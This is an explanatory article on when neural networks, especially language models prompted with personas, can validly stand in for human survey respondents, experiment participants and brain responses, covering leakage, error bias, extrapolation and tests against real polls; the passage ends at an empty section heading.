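# Neural Networks as Stand-ins for Human Subjects, and When the Substitution Is Valid

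## How neural networks are used in place of people

Neural networks are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of examples. Over the past decade or so, researchers in several fields have begun to use them in place of human subjects. Social scientists and pollsters give questionnaires to language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next. Vision scientists use networks trained on photographs to predict which images people will fail to recognise. Neuroscientists fit networks to recordings of brain activity and then experiment on the fitted network. In each case, the network's output replaces an answer, a perception or a brain response that researchers would otherwise have to measure. Researchers disagree about when results from these stand-ins also apply to people, and the evidence varies considerably between kinds of network.

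*Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022) is a much-cited study that used a language model in place of survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and described each one's background in a few first-person sentences, with details such as race, age, ideology and party. They gave each description to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". They then compared the completions with the votes the respondents had reported, and overall the two agreed closely.

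A vision model can be used to predict which pictures people will misread. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) flashed photographs of animals at 62 people for 17 milliseconds each and asked which of 16 kinds of animal they had seen. People got about three quarters of the unaltered photographs right. A network that had never been given any of their answers scored each photograph for the correct animal, and people made more mistakes on photographs with low scores. When one correct and one mistaken response were drawn at random, the photograph identified correctly had the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

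The third case involves the brain's language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond to language. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicts how strongly these regions will respond to any sentence. It predicted a strong response to "Turin loves me not, nor will." and a weak one to "We were sitting on the couch." New volunteers then read 250 sentences with strong predicted responses and 250 with weak ones in a brain scanner. On average, their language networks responded more strongly to the first set.

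### Origins

Researchers first used neural networks in place of people to study vision. During the 2010s they found that networks trained to recognise objects also predicted activity along the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that humans and monkeys use to recognise what they see. In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict both the neural activity and the behaviour of primates. But the early networks made different mistakes from people. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people and networks were about equally accurate on clean images, but that people were far more accurate on distorted ones. It found no significant correlation between their errors. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), a network given further training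 on distorted images confused categories in a somewhat more human pattern. The network that Talbot and colleagues used seven years later had been through a tougher version of this training, and its scores did track human errors.

Neuroscientists extended the method to language around 2020, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) now ranks language models as the best available models of the human language network. Simulated survey respondents have a separate and shorter history. Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon sampling," posted their preprint in September 2022, and the journal *Political Analysis* published the final version in February 2023. By October 2026 there were several sought-after startups and hundreds of research papers on the practice, according to the computer scientist Ben Recht, who thinks it is a bad idea. In *Frontiers in Making up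 People* (2026), Recht recalls that when he first heard of it in 2024, he doubted that anyone took it seriously.

### How the stand-ins are built

Persona prompting is the easiest method, because the researcher changes only the input to an existing language model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. The researcher writes persona prompts that each describe a person and tell the model to answer as that person, then asks the survey question once with each prompt. The researcher treats each reply as one draw from the answers that such people would give, and combines the replies into an estimate for the population. The set of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample.

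Researchers can get an answer from the model in several ways, and the choice affects the result. They can take the one option the model prints, or use the probabilities it assigns to all the options before printing one. They can also prompt it for the answers of 30 people at once, or for the percentage of people who would choose each option. According to Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Nicole Meister and colleagues at Stanford found that the internal probabilities matched human answers rather poorly and that the last two methods did better. For rating scales, the firm PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive developed another method, described in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The model replies in free text, and software converts the reply into a rating by measuring how similar it is to a reference statement for each point on the scale.

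A digital twin uses the same technique with much more material about one real individual. The prompt may hold the transcript of a long interview or a person's answers to earlier surveys, and the model predicts what that particular person would answer next. (Some neuroscientists also call a network fitted to brain recordings a digital twin; "encoding model" is the clearer name for that.)

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model itself. The researcher writes out records of what people did in past studies as text, then trains the model further on them until it gives higher probability to the choices people made. Binz and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on data from psychology experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose answers they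 had kept out of the training data, and on whole experiments they had kept out. The second test is much harder, because the model can pass the first by learning how people usually behave in a task that was in its training data.

Talbot and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs labelled with a thousand categories. They used adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly changes the pixels at each step in whatever way most misleads the network, and the network has to learn the right label anyway. This makes the network "robust", and the features it relies on become closer to the ones people use. The score in their experiment was the network's logit for the correct animal, the raw number it computes for a category before converting the numbers for all categories into probabilities.

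An encoding model has two parts, as *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) explains: a feature extractor, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a linear readout, which turns those numbers into a predicted brain response. The extractor is usually a language model that somebody else has already trained. Tuckute and colleagues had five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner and averaged their responses, which gave one number *y* per sentence. They ran the same sentences through GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and recorded its internal activity as a vector *x*. Then they looked for weights *w* such that *w·x* comes close to *y*. GPT2-XL yields 1,600 numbers per sentence, so with only 1,000 sentences an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly and predict nothing. They therefore used ridge regression, which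 minimises

Σ(*y* − *w·x*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

where the second term penalises large weights and λ sets how heavily. Once the weights are in place, the model returns a prediction for any sentence at all.

Other groups fit a separate model to each small region of the brain and use much more data per person. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) reports on three people who each listened to 20 hours of speech in the scanner. The study kept only the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) whose responses to new material the model could predict reasonably well.

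These stand-ins use human data at different stages, which affects what a match with human results shows. Talbot's network was trained on correct labels and not on human mistakes, so its success at matching those mistakes counts as prediction. An encoding model is trained on human responses to one set of sentences, so only its performance on other sentences counts. A commercial language model's training text may include the published results of a survey, a problem known as leakage, and there is often no way to check.

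### Why researchers want them

The most obvious reason to use neural networks in place of people is cost. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), while Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for GPT-3's answers in the first of their studies. The $29 excludes the cost of the human survey that supplied the personas, but the gap is large enough that the point still holds. The model's answers also arrive almost immediately.

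Researchers can put far more questions to a neural network than to a person. Simulated respondents do not tire of a long questionnaire, and a model can be given two wordings of the same question in separate sessions without the first affecting the second. The advantage is greatest in brain research. Tuckute and colleagues used a model to rank about 1.8 million sentences by predicted brain response and selected a few hundred. At their scanning rate of 500 sentences a session, one volunteer would have needed about 3,600 sessions to read them all.

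Simulated participants have also been proposed for studies that would be too harmful to run with people. Hullman and colleagues mention proposals to simulate riskier versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, the 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. Others have proposed using simulated participants in research on suicide, where the questions themselves might hurt a vulnerable person. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* quotes Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics, who considers this very dangerous because a model's answers may misrepresent the group and then affect how the group is treated. His objection also applies beyond suicide research, because when ethics or access keeps researchers away from a group, they have the least human data for checking the model. The same article describes a review of 13 papers and three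 commercial products. In it, William Agnew and colleagues raise a different objection, that research with human participants is meant to represent and include the people it studies, and even an accurate simulation leaves them out.

### Replacing, piloting and supplementing

How much an error matters depends on how the researcher uses the simulated answers. The most ambitious use is to replace human answers altogether. The researcher checks the model against people in one setting, then relies on it in a related setting where no human data exist. Some companies already sell opinion research of this kind, but established pollsters have been more cautious. Pew Research Center does not ask AI in place of the public, and Gallup studies simulated responses but has ruled them out for its published population estimates. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that a survey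 panel of digital twins tested by Pew estimated the public mood poorly. In vision research, *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) proposes using a model of early vision for much of the work of measuring how accurately people read charts, after such a model reproduced human judgements of scatterplots, but concedes that the model cannot replace user studies entirely.

Piloting is a less demanding use of the model. A researcher first runs a planned study on simulated participants to find confusing instructions, estimate the direction of an effect, or pick the most promising of many designs. The researcher then discards the simulated answers and runs the real study with people. Luke Hewitt, who has tested language models against past experiments, told Miller that he would now simulate any study of attitudes to climate or vaccines before running it. A bad simulation at this stage can waste time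 or lead someone to drop a good idea, but it doesn't add false data to the published results.

Supplementing adds simulated answers to a human sample. A few hundred people answer a set of questions, and a model simulates answers to the same questions for them and for thousands of others. Researchers measure the model's error by comparing its answers with those the people gave, then use a statistical adjustment called calibration to correct the combined estimate for that error. David Broska, a Stanford sociologist who developed one such design, describes the model's answers as cheaper than human answers but less informative.

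### Four measures

A distribution of answers is the share of respondents who choose each option, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a model that gave exactly this split when asked for the percentages but chose A every time in 200 separate calls that asked for a single answer. A silicon sample made from those 200 answers would show everyone choosing A. This fault more often takes a milder form called compressed variance, in which simulated answers vary less than real people's do.

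Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If people rate three advertisements 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 and a model rates them 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1, although every simulated rating is four points too high. A high correlation may therefore be enough to choose the best advertisement but not to forecast how many people will like it.

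A treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between people who received an intervention and a control group who did not. If 52% of people who read a message about vaccines intend to get vaccinated, compared with 47% of the control group, the effect is 5 percentage points. A model that predicted 72% and 67% would get the effect exactly right, even though both predictions were 20 points too high.

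The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people and neurons respond differently to the same thing on different occasions. Researchers usually estimate it by presenting the same item several times. Tuckute and colleagues showed each sentence only once per person, so they estimated the ceiling from the agreement between their five readers. It was 0.56, which means that only about 31% of the variation in the averaged responses (0.56 squared) came from the sentences themselves. Their model's correlation with the responses to sentences outside its training set was 0.38, about two thirds of the ceiling. Surveys also have a ceiling, because people contradict themselves. If a respondent repeats 80% of her own answers two weeks later and her digital twin matches 60% of them, the twin's score is three quarters of her own consistency.

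## What must hold for simulated answers to replace human ones

A language model can match people on every question a researcher checks and still give misleading answers in the next study. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out what a researcher must assume to rule this out. They treat the model as a black box that turns one text into another, so their argument does not depend on how any particular model works. Their two conditions are that the model must not do better on the tested questions because they were in its training data, and that its errors must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Hullman and colleagues apply both conditions to experiments with simulated participants.

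### No leakage

Researchers test a model on some scenarios so that they can rely on it in others. (A scenario is whatever the participants read, such as a survey question or the instructions for a game.) If the tested scenarios were in the training data and the others were not, the test overstates the model's accuracy. Suppose a pollster wants estimates for 1,000 questions, and the web holds published results for 100 of them. The model's estimates are off by 1 point on those 100, which it has memorised, and by 5 points on the rest. Its average error over all 1,000 is 4.6 points, but a pollster who checks only the published questions, because those have human answers to compare, will measure an error of 1 point.

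Ludwig and colleagues trace the gap to one expression. Let *T* record whether a given question was in the training data or not. For each question, they take

P(*T* | the researcher tested the question) / P(*T*) − 1

which is zero when learning that the researcher tested a question does not change the probability that the model trained on it. In the pollster's case, a tested question was certainly in the training data, compared with a 10% chance for a question picked blindly. The expression is therefore 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 for the memorised questions and 0/0.9 − 1 = −1 for the others. Multiplying it by the model's error on each question and averaging over all 1,000 gives −3.6, exactly the gap between the true error of 4.6 and the measured error of 1.

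Ludwig and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for memorised text using descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. Given the first half of each description, the model completed 344 of them word for word. That is a small share, but a model can also benefit from text it cannot recite. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation, because only 7.4% of the bills passed and always answering "no" would have scored 92.6%. Telling the model to ignore everything after a bill's introduction only reduced the exact completions from 344 to 330. With financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction increased them from 60 to 73.

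Careful study design works better than instructions. A researcher can choose a model with published weights and study only material that appeared after the weights were released, or use confidential documents that never reached the public web. The first option is rarely possible with commercial models, because companies keep the training data secret and may change a model without announcing it. Random sampling works even when nobody knows what the model was trained on. If the pollster draws 50 questions at random from the full 1,000 and puts them to people, the model will have memorised about five of them, and the measured error will be close to 4.6.

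Few researchers have taken such precautions. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 53 studies that compared language models with human subjects. Only one compared the model's predictions for novel scenarios with people's predictions.

### Errors that leave the estimate unchanged

Even when nothing has leaked, a small error can produce a false conclusion. Suppose the supporters of two political parties both donate 50 dollars to charity on average, but a model simulates averages of 53 dollars for the first party and 47 for the second. If the groups are the same size, these errors cancel and the overall average is exactly right. But the simulated averages differ by 6 dollars between the parties, while the real ones are equal.

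The size of the mistake follows from a standard formula. Let *Z* be 1 for supporters of the first party and 0 for supporters of the second, and let the error be the simulated donation minus the real one. A regression of donations on party will then miss the true difference by

Cov(*Z*, error) / Var(*Z*)

The covariance, which measures how much the error rises and falls with *Z*, is 1.5 here. Dividing it by the variance of *Z*, 0.25, gives 6. The average error does not appear in the formula.

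Ludwig and colleagues state the condition for any quantity a researcher might estimate. Statisticians define many quantities as the value that makes some average equal to zero. The mean *μ*, for instance, is the value at which *Y* − *μ* averages zero. Write *g* for the expression to be averaged, *θ* for the quantity of interest, *Y* for the human answer, *Ŷ* for the simulated answer and *X* for the other variables in the analysis, such as party. The substitution is safe if

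E[*g*(*Ŷ*, *X*; *θ*)] = E[*g*(*Y*, *X*; *θ*)] for every value of *θ*

Simulated answers can give an accurate mean only if their errors average zero. They can give an accurate difference between two groups only if the average error is the same in both. The model in the example meets the first condition but not the second, so a researcher who has validated a model for one purpose cannot assume that it will serve another.

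Ludwig and colleagues prove that even a highly accurate model can distort an estimate, although if no answer is off by more than some amount *δ*, the distortion cannot exceed a fixed multiple of *δ*. To be safe for every question a researcher might ask, a model would have to reproduce the human answer everywhere. Persona prompts also give us reason to expect errors that differ between groups, because they usually name the group. Hullman and colleagues cite work in which models answering as members of a demographic group tended to give answers closer to what outsiders expect of that group than to what its members say.

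Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated what happens when a regression treats imperfect labels as correct. They studied labels for documents, such as whether a social media post contains hate speech, but the statistics are the same for simulated respondents. In the simulation, 90% of the labels were correct. The regression's 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions, but they contained it only about 40% of the time.

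Simulating more respondents makes this problem worse because the bias stays the same while the researcher becomes more certain of a difference that does not exist. If individual donations have a standard deviation of 20 dollars, 100 simulated donors per party give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 11.5 dollars around the false difference of 6 dollars. With 10,000 per party, the interval shrinks to about 5.4 to 6.6 dollars.

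Without human data, researchers often cannot tell when simulated answers are wrong. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's later share returns. The size of the relationship, and sometimes its direction, changed with the model and the prompt. A researcher with no human labels cannot tell which of the 45 versions to believe, and one who wants a particular result can keep rewording the prompt until it appears. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated participants can add to a small human sample but cannot fully replace it.

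### When a prompt changes more than the treatment

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) use shopping to demonstrate a further weakness of simulated experiments. In an ordinary experiment, a researcher shows each shopper a randomly chosen price, which cannot change what the shopper paid last month. In a simulated experiment, the model generates what the shopper paid last month from a prompt that contains the price, so changing the price can also change the shopper's past.

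Gui and Toubia set 11 prices for each of 40 grocery products, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, where an expensive carton of juice often stands among other expensive cartons. But an experiment is supposed to change only the price, and here the other details changed with it, so their effects are confounded with the effect of the price. In the formula above, *Z* is now the price, and the error varies with it.

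Gui and Toubia asked 1,000 people in the United States whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price, and asked a language model a similar question. Fewer people said they would buy as the price rose. The model's share of "yes" answers first rose with the price and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia left out the unrealistic price of zero.

They trace the problem to ambiguity. "The product is priced at $4. Do you buy it?" could be a question about shoppers in general who find the product at $4, or about what happens when an experimenter sets the price to $4. Statisticians write the first as P(buy | price = 4) and the second as P(buy | do(price = 4)), and the two can have different answers. When they do, no model can get both right from the same prompt. A simulated experiment can still succeed if the model happens to treat the prompt as an experiment, but greater capability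 alone cannot guarantee the right answer.

Specifying the missing details in the prompt can reduce the error, but it can also introduce new ones. Adding demographic details improved the simulated demand curve but did not fully correct it. Stating a fixed price for a competing product caused a new distortion. Simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often ignore the competitor's price, but the prompt had made it prominent. As Gui and Toubia expanded the persona from 14 characteristics to 30, the error fell and then rose.

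Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model how the experiment is designed. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants so that they do not give the answer they think the researcher wants, and most simulations have done the same. Gui and Toubia instead told the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer did not know this. The error fell for every model they tried, by between 1% and just over 60%. They also changed the model's role from the customer to an expert predicting the customer's answer, so the disclosure may not account for the whole improvement.

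Fine-tuning on human data improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions much more than revealing the design did. With the blind prompt, its predicted probabilities of purchase differed from the human ones by 53 percentage points on average, and revealing the design reduced this gap to 40. Fine-tuning on people's answers about other kinds of product reduced it to 13 with the blind prompt, and to 11 when both the training and test prompts revealed the design.

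### The extrapolator's circle

Hullman and colleagues point out that if researchers could be confident that a model's errors did not distort an estimate, they would no longer need the simulation. Philosophers of science know this difficulty from animal research, and Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* called it the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains that scientists study rats because they cannot run the same experiment on people. To justify applying the result to people, they must show that rats and people are alike in the ways that matter, but if they knew enough about people to show that, they might already know the answer.

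One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when scientists know least, because they cannot name differences they have not discovered. The same objection applies to any population or kind of question on which nobody has yet tested a language model.

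Another response is to adjust for known differences. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, examines this approach in economics. Suppose extra lessons make schooling more effective in one place, and a planner wants to predict results in another place where fewer pupils receive them. The planner can adjust for that difference, but the prediction also assumes that the lessons work the same way in both places. If pupils in the second place are stigmatised for needing help, the lessons may lower their results. A silicon sample depends on a similar assumption. Researchers can match the personas to the population's mix of ages and incomes, but the estimate will still be wrong if age affects the model's answers differently from people's.

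Steel's solution is to compare the model and its target only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, which cause liver cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease. Researchers could not ethically give people the poisons, so they compared how the three species break them down. Mice neutralise them very effectively at the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore establish that the rat was the better guide without tracing the whole process in humans.

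Khosrowi accepts that the method is promising but argues that it is hard to use for predicting the effects of something that has never been tried in the target population. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had fallen ill. He contrasts this with a plan to hand out mosquito nets in a region that has never had them. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. No existing data from the region can show which will happen, because nobody there has a net. Handing out some nets to find out would be the experiment the planner hoped to avoid. Khosrowi suggests asking residents what they would do with a net, which could reveal an important difference without measuring the effect on malaria.

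A researcher simulating reactions to a message nobody has yet read is in much the same position as the planner. Interviews with a few intended readers could show that their interpretation differs from the simulated one, but not how much the message would change their behaviour. Comparing stages is harder because it requires evidence about which processes inside a network correspond to processes in a person, which is a separate dispute.

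### Random sampling from a defined set

Random sampling partly avoids this circularity. The researcher lists every scenario of interest in advance, draws some at random, and collects human answers only for those. Manning and Horton (2025) used this method in *General Social Agents* to test predictions of how people play simple games.

Manning and Horton first needed prompts that would work beyond a single game. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. If people sharing $20 tend to offer between $6 and $9, the prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" will reproduce their offers, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. Testing the prompt on held-back answers from the $20 game would not reveal this problem, because it would match those too. A prompt such as "you are self-interested but fair" could apply to either sum. They therefore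 took their prompts from theories of behaviour and checked them on games with different rules.

The main example in one study was a game in which each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. The researchers gave GPT-4o prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning, then chose the mixture of prompts whose responses best matched a set of fewer than 200 human answers. In four new games with other number ranges, this mixture's prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without such prompts. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched human answers in one version of the original game but not in others.

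In the larger test, 4,500 people each played one of 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320, which covered every possible combination of the rules and payoffs. In the average game, the simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the moves people made as GPT-4o did without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction from game theory in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the confidence intervals for these figures apply to all 883,320, including any that were in the training data.

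The guarantee covers only the games on the list, played by people from the population studied, so it does not extend to auctions. It also concerns average performance across games, and about three players per game is too few to learn much about any single game. A good average does not ensure that the condition on errors holds. If the simulated players were too generous when the bonus was large and too selfish when it was small, they could predict well overall and still give the wrong effect of raising the bonus. Manning and Horton did not have to study people in every game, but they still had to study people in the kind of game they wanted to predict.

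### Validating first or simulating first

Researchers have mostly checked simulations less formally. Hullman and colleagues describe two such approaches, using terms from Kozlowski and Evans (2025). In a validate-then-simulate study, the researcher shows that a model matches people in one setting, then uses it in place of people in a related setting. In a simulate-then-validate study, the researcher tries out many ideas on the model, then tests the promising ones on people.

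Validating a model in one setting before using it in another is vulnerable to every problem described above, and the risk grows as the settings become less alike. Changing the number of rounds in a game the model already predicts well is a modest step, but some researchers have gone much further. One group found that language models reproduced the main patterns in trust games, in which one player gives another money in the hope of getting some back, and argued that the models could be used to study human trust more broadly. Binz and colleagues wrote that Centaur, their model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Tests on held-out experiments support part of that claim, but those experiments were not a random sample of all such experiments, so the results provide no statistical guarantee for the rest.

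Simulating first avoids the circle because the final evidence comes from people. LaFollette and Shanks (1995) similarly thought it plausible that animal experiments could suggest fruitful hypotheses about human biology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 1,000 designs for an experiment, of which 100 would produce a real effect. A model predicts an effect for 80 of those 100, and also for 360 of the 900 that would produce none. If the researcher publishes the simulated results, 360 of the 440 reported effects will be false. If she instead runs the 440 designs on people, she will find most of the 80 real effects and expose most of the model's false predictions, with fewer than half the experiments needed to test all 1,000 designs.

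How much this saves depends on how well the model separates real effects from false ones, and social scientists often study small effects. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both mistakes involved smaller effects. They suggest that laboratories report both the human results and how they used a model to choose designs, so that others can learn how reliable the choice was. Such reports would still miss the 20 real effects that the model rejected in the example. To estimate that loss, a laboratory would also have to test a random sample of the rejected designs on people.

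## Simulated respondents against real surveys and elections

Surveys provide more human answers to check a language model against than any other kind of study, and elections also show how people actually voted. Argyle and colleagues ran the first prominent checks in 2022, with encouraging results. Later tests covered more topics, smaller groups and events that had not yet happened, and the models have mostly done worse on them.

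### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had learned the opinions of many different groups from their writing, rather than the single set of opinions people often imply when they call a language model biased. They also argued that a persona prompt could select the right group's opinions. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. They should be able to infer from an answer what sort of person the prompt described. The answer should follow naturally from the persona in content and tone. The model's answers should also be related to one another, and to traits such as age and religion, as they are among people.

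Their first study tested the first two criteria. Real respondents and GPT-3 each listed words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged the lists without knowing who had written them. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

The voting study compared GPT-3's choices with those of survey respondents in three presidential elections. The correlations were 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. The 2020 figure is the most impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election. But GPT-3's estimate of the overall vote was least accurate that year. It gave Donald Trump 47% of the vote, while only 41% of the respondents had voted for him.

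The personas in this study included each respondent's party and ideology, and an American's party usually predicts their vote. Predicting the votes of people with no party is a fairer test, and GPT-3 failed it, according to the literature summary *AI-generated survey data*. A third study tested the last criterion by having GPT-3 fill in one missing trait at a time from the others. The resulting associations between traits were close to those in the human data.

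### Early failures

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues studied the opinions models give when not told whom to imitate. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group's answers were closer to those of the US public as a whole than any model's were. Persona prompts moved a model's answers towards those of the group named in the prompt, but the models still represented some groups much better than others.

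Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner doubted that such comparisons measured opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), they gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and shuffled the order of the options. The models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. After the shuffling cancelled out this bias, models of every size split their answers almost evenly between the options.

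A model that always picks option A can appear to share a group's views. Suppose 52% of one group would answer yes to a question, compared with 80% of another. If the options are shuffled, the model answers yes half the time, so it seems to agree with the first group even though its answers don't depend on the question. The groups that models seemed to represent best in this study were the ones whose answers were closest to an even split.

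*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) examined the use of simulated answers for statistics. ChatGPT was given the personas of respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked to rate their feelings towards various social and political groups. Its average ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, but this is a loose test because people's ratings of political groups differ widely.

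The simulated ratings varied far less than the human ones, a fault called compressed variance. This fault leads researchers to overestimate how precise their results are. Suppose real ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, but simulated ones have a standard deviation of 10. A researcher who wants to know the average to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, needs (1.96 × 25 / 2)² ≈ 600 people. If she planned the study from the simulated ratings, she would calculate that she needs only (1.96 × 10 / 2)² ≈ 96.

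The simulation reproduced averages better than relationships between variables. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and simulated ratings to estimate how warmth towards a group depends on traits such as age and party. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign, which would lead a researcher to report, for example, that a trait makes people warmer towards a group when it makes them cooler. The same prompt also produced different answers over three months, which made the results hard to reproduce.

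All of these studies used models now several generations old, so their error rates do not describe current systems, but researchers have kept finding the same kinds of error in newer models.

### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Verasight, an American company that surveys panels of real people, has tested simulated respondents repeatedly since 2025. In its first report, *Synthetic Sampling Report* (Morris, 2025), the average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the language model.

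Accuracy also depended on the subject of the question. The simulated answers were about 4 points off on Trump's approval rating, little worse than the difference between two ordinary polls, but far less accurate on less familiar questions. Polls of Trump's approval are widely published online, so a model can roughly reproduce that figure from its training data.

Even the approval figure was less accurate than it looked. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the model misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. If 55% of the sample disapproved, that alone would raise his approval by 11 points, so errors in the other direction must have offset at least 7 points for the total to be only 4 points off. Errors don't reliably cancel in smaller groups. The model's estimates were off by an average of roughly 15 points for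 Hispanic and Black respondents, and by as much as 30 points in some small subgroups.

In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, neither switching to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, nor giving the model more information about each person reliably improved accuracy.

Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, when it compared its digital twins' answers with high-quality polls. Smith reports that the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), he adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal when the public was divided.

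Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that simulations were substantially less accurate for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, contrary to some researchers' hope that simulation would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Training data probably contains little text by people with these combinations of traits, and a persona prompt that combines "Black" with "Republican" gives the model strong but conflicting cues. Kennedy and colleagues still found the models impressive compared with other sources of synthetic data, given how easy they are to use, but judged them far from disrupting opinion research.

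### Flattening and stereotyping

Models can describe a group inaccurately despite being trained on so much text. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace this problem to two features of training.

People writing online seldom say who they are. A passage about blindness, for example, may come from a blind person or from a sighted person imagining what it is like, and the model learns from both. A prompt to answer as a blind person can therefore produce what sighted people think a blind person would say, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. Training also rewards a model for assigning high probability to likely text, so its answers tend to repeat the group's most typical views and leave out the less common ones. The researchers call this flattening.

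Wang and colleagues tested both predictions with 3,200 people, 16 demographic identities and four language models. They compared what the models wrote with what members of each group wrote about themselves and what outsiders wrote when imagining they were members. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders'. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members. Replacing an explicit label with a name common in the group reduced misportrayal, and adding randomness to word choice made the answers more varied, but neither removed the problem.

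Simulated respondents can also distort how attitudes relate to one another, which checking questions one at a time would not reveal. People's views on gun control partly predict their views on abortion, and political scientists measure the strength of such links by how much of the variation in all the answers a single left-to-right dimension could explain. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, used this measure to compare 28 models with real respondents on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The simulated respondents' beliefs did not fit together as real people's do, so they failed Argyle and colleagues' fourth criterion.

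The evidence conflicts on whether models make groups look too different or too similar. Pew found exaggerated differences, while Verasight found differences that were too small when it simulated voters in the 2026 Senate elections. The way researchers turn a model's output into answers may partly explain the conflict. Suppose 55% of one party and 45% of the other support a policy. If a model gives every persona its party's most common answer, support will be 100% in one party and 0% in the other, so a 10-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If the true figures are 70% and 55%, the same method gives 100% in both parties, and the gap disappears. Averaging the model's probabilities avoids these extremes, but if the model is unsure about everyone, the averages will move towards 50% and the groups will look too similar.

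### The effect of training a model to be an assistant

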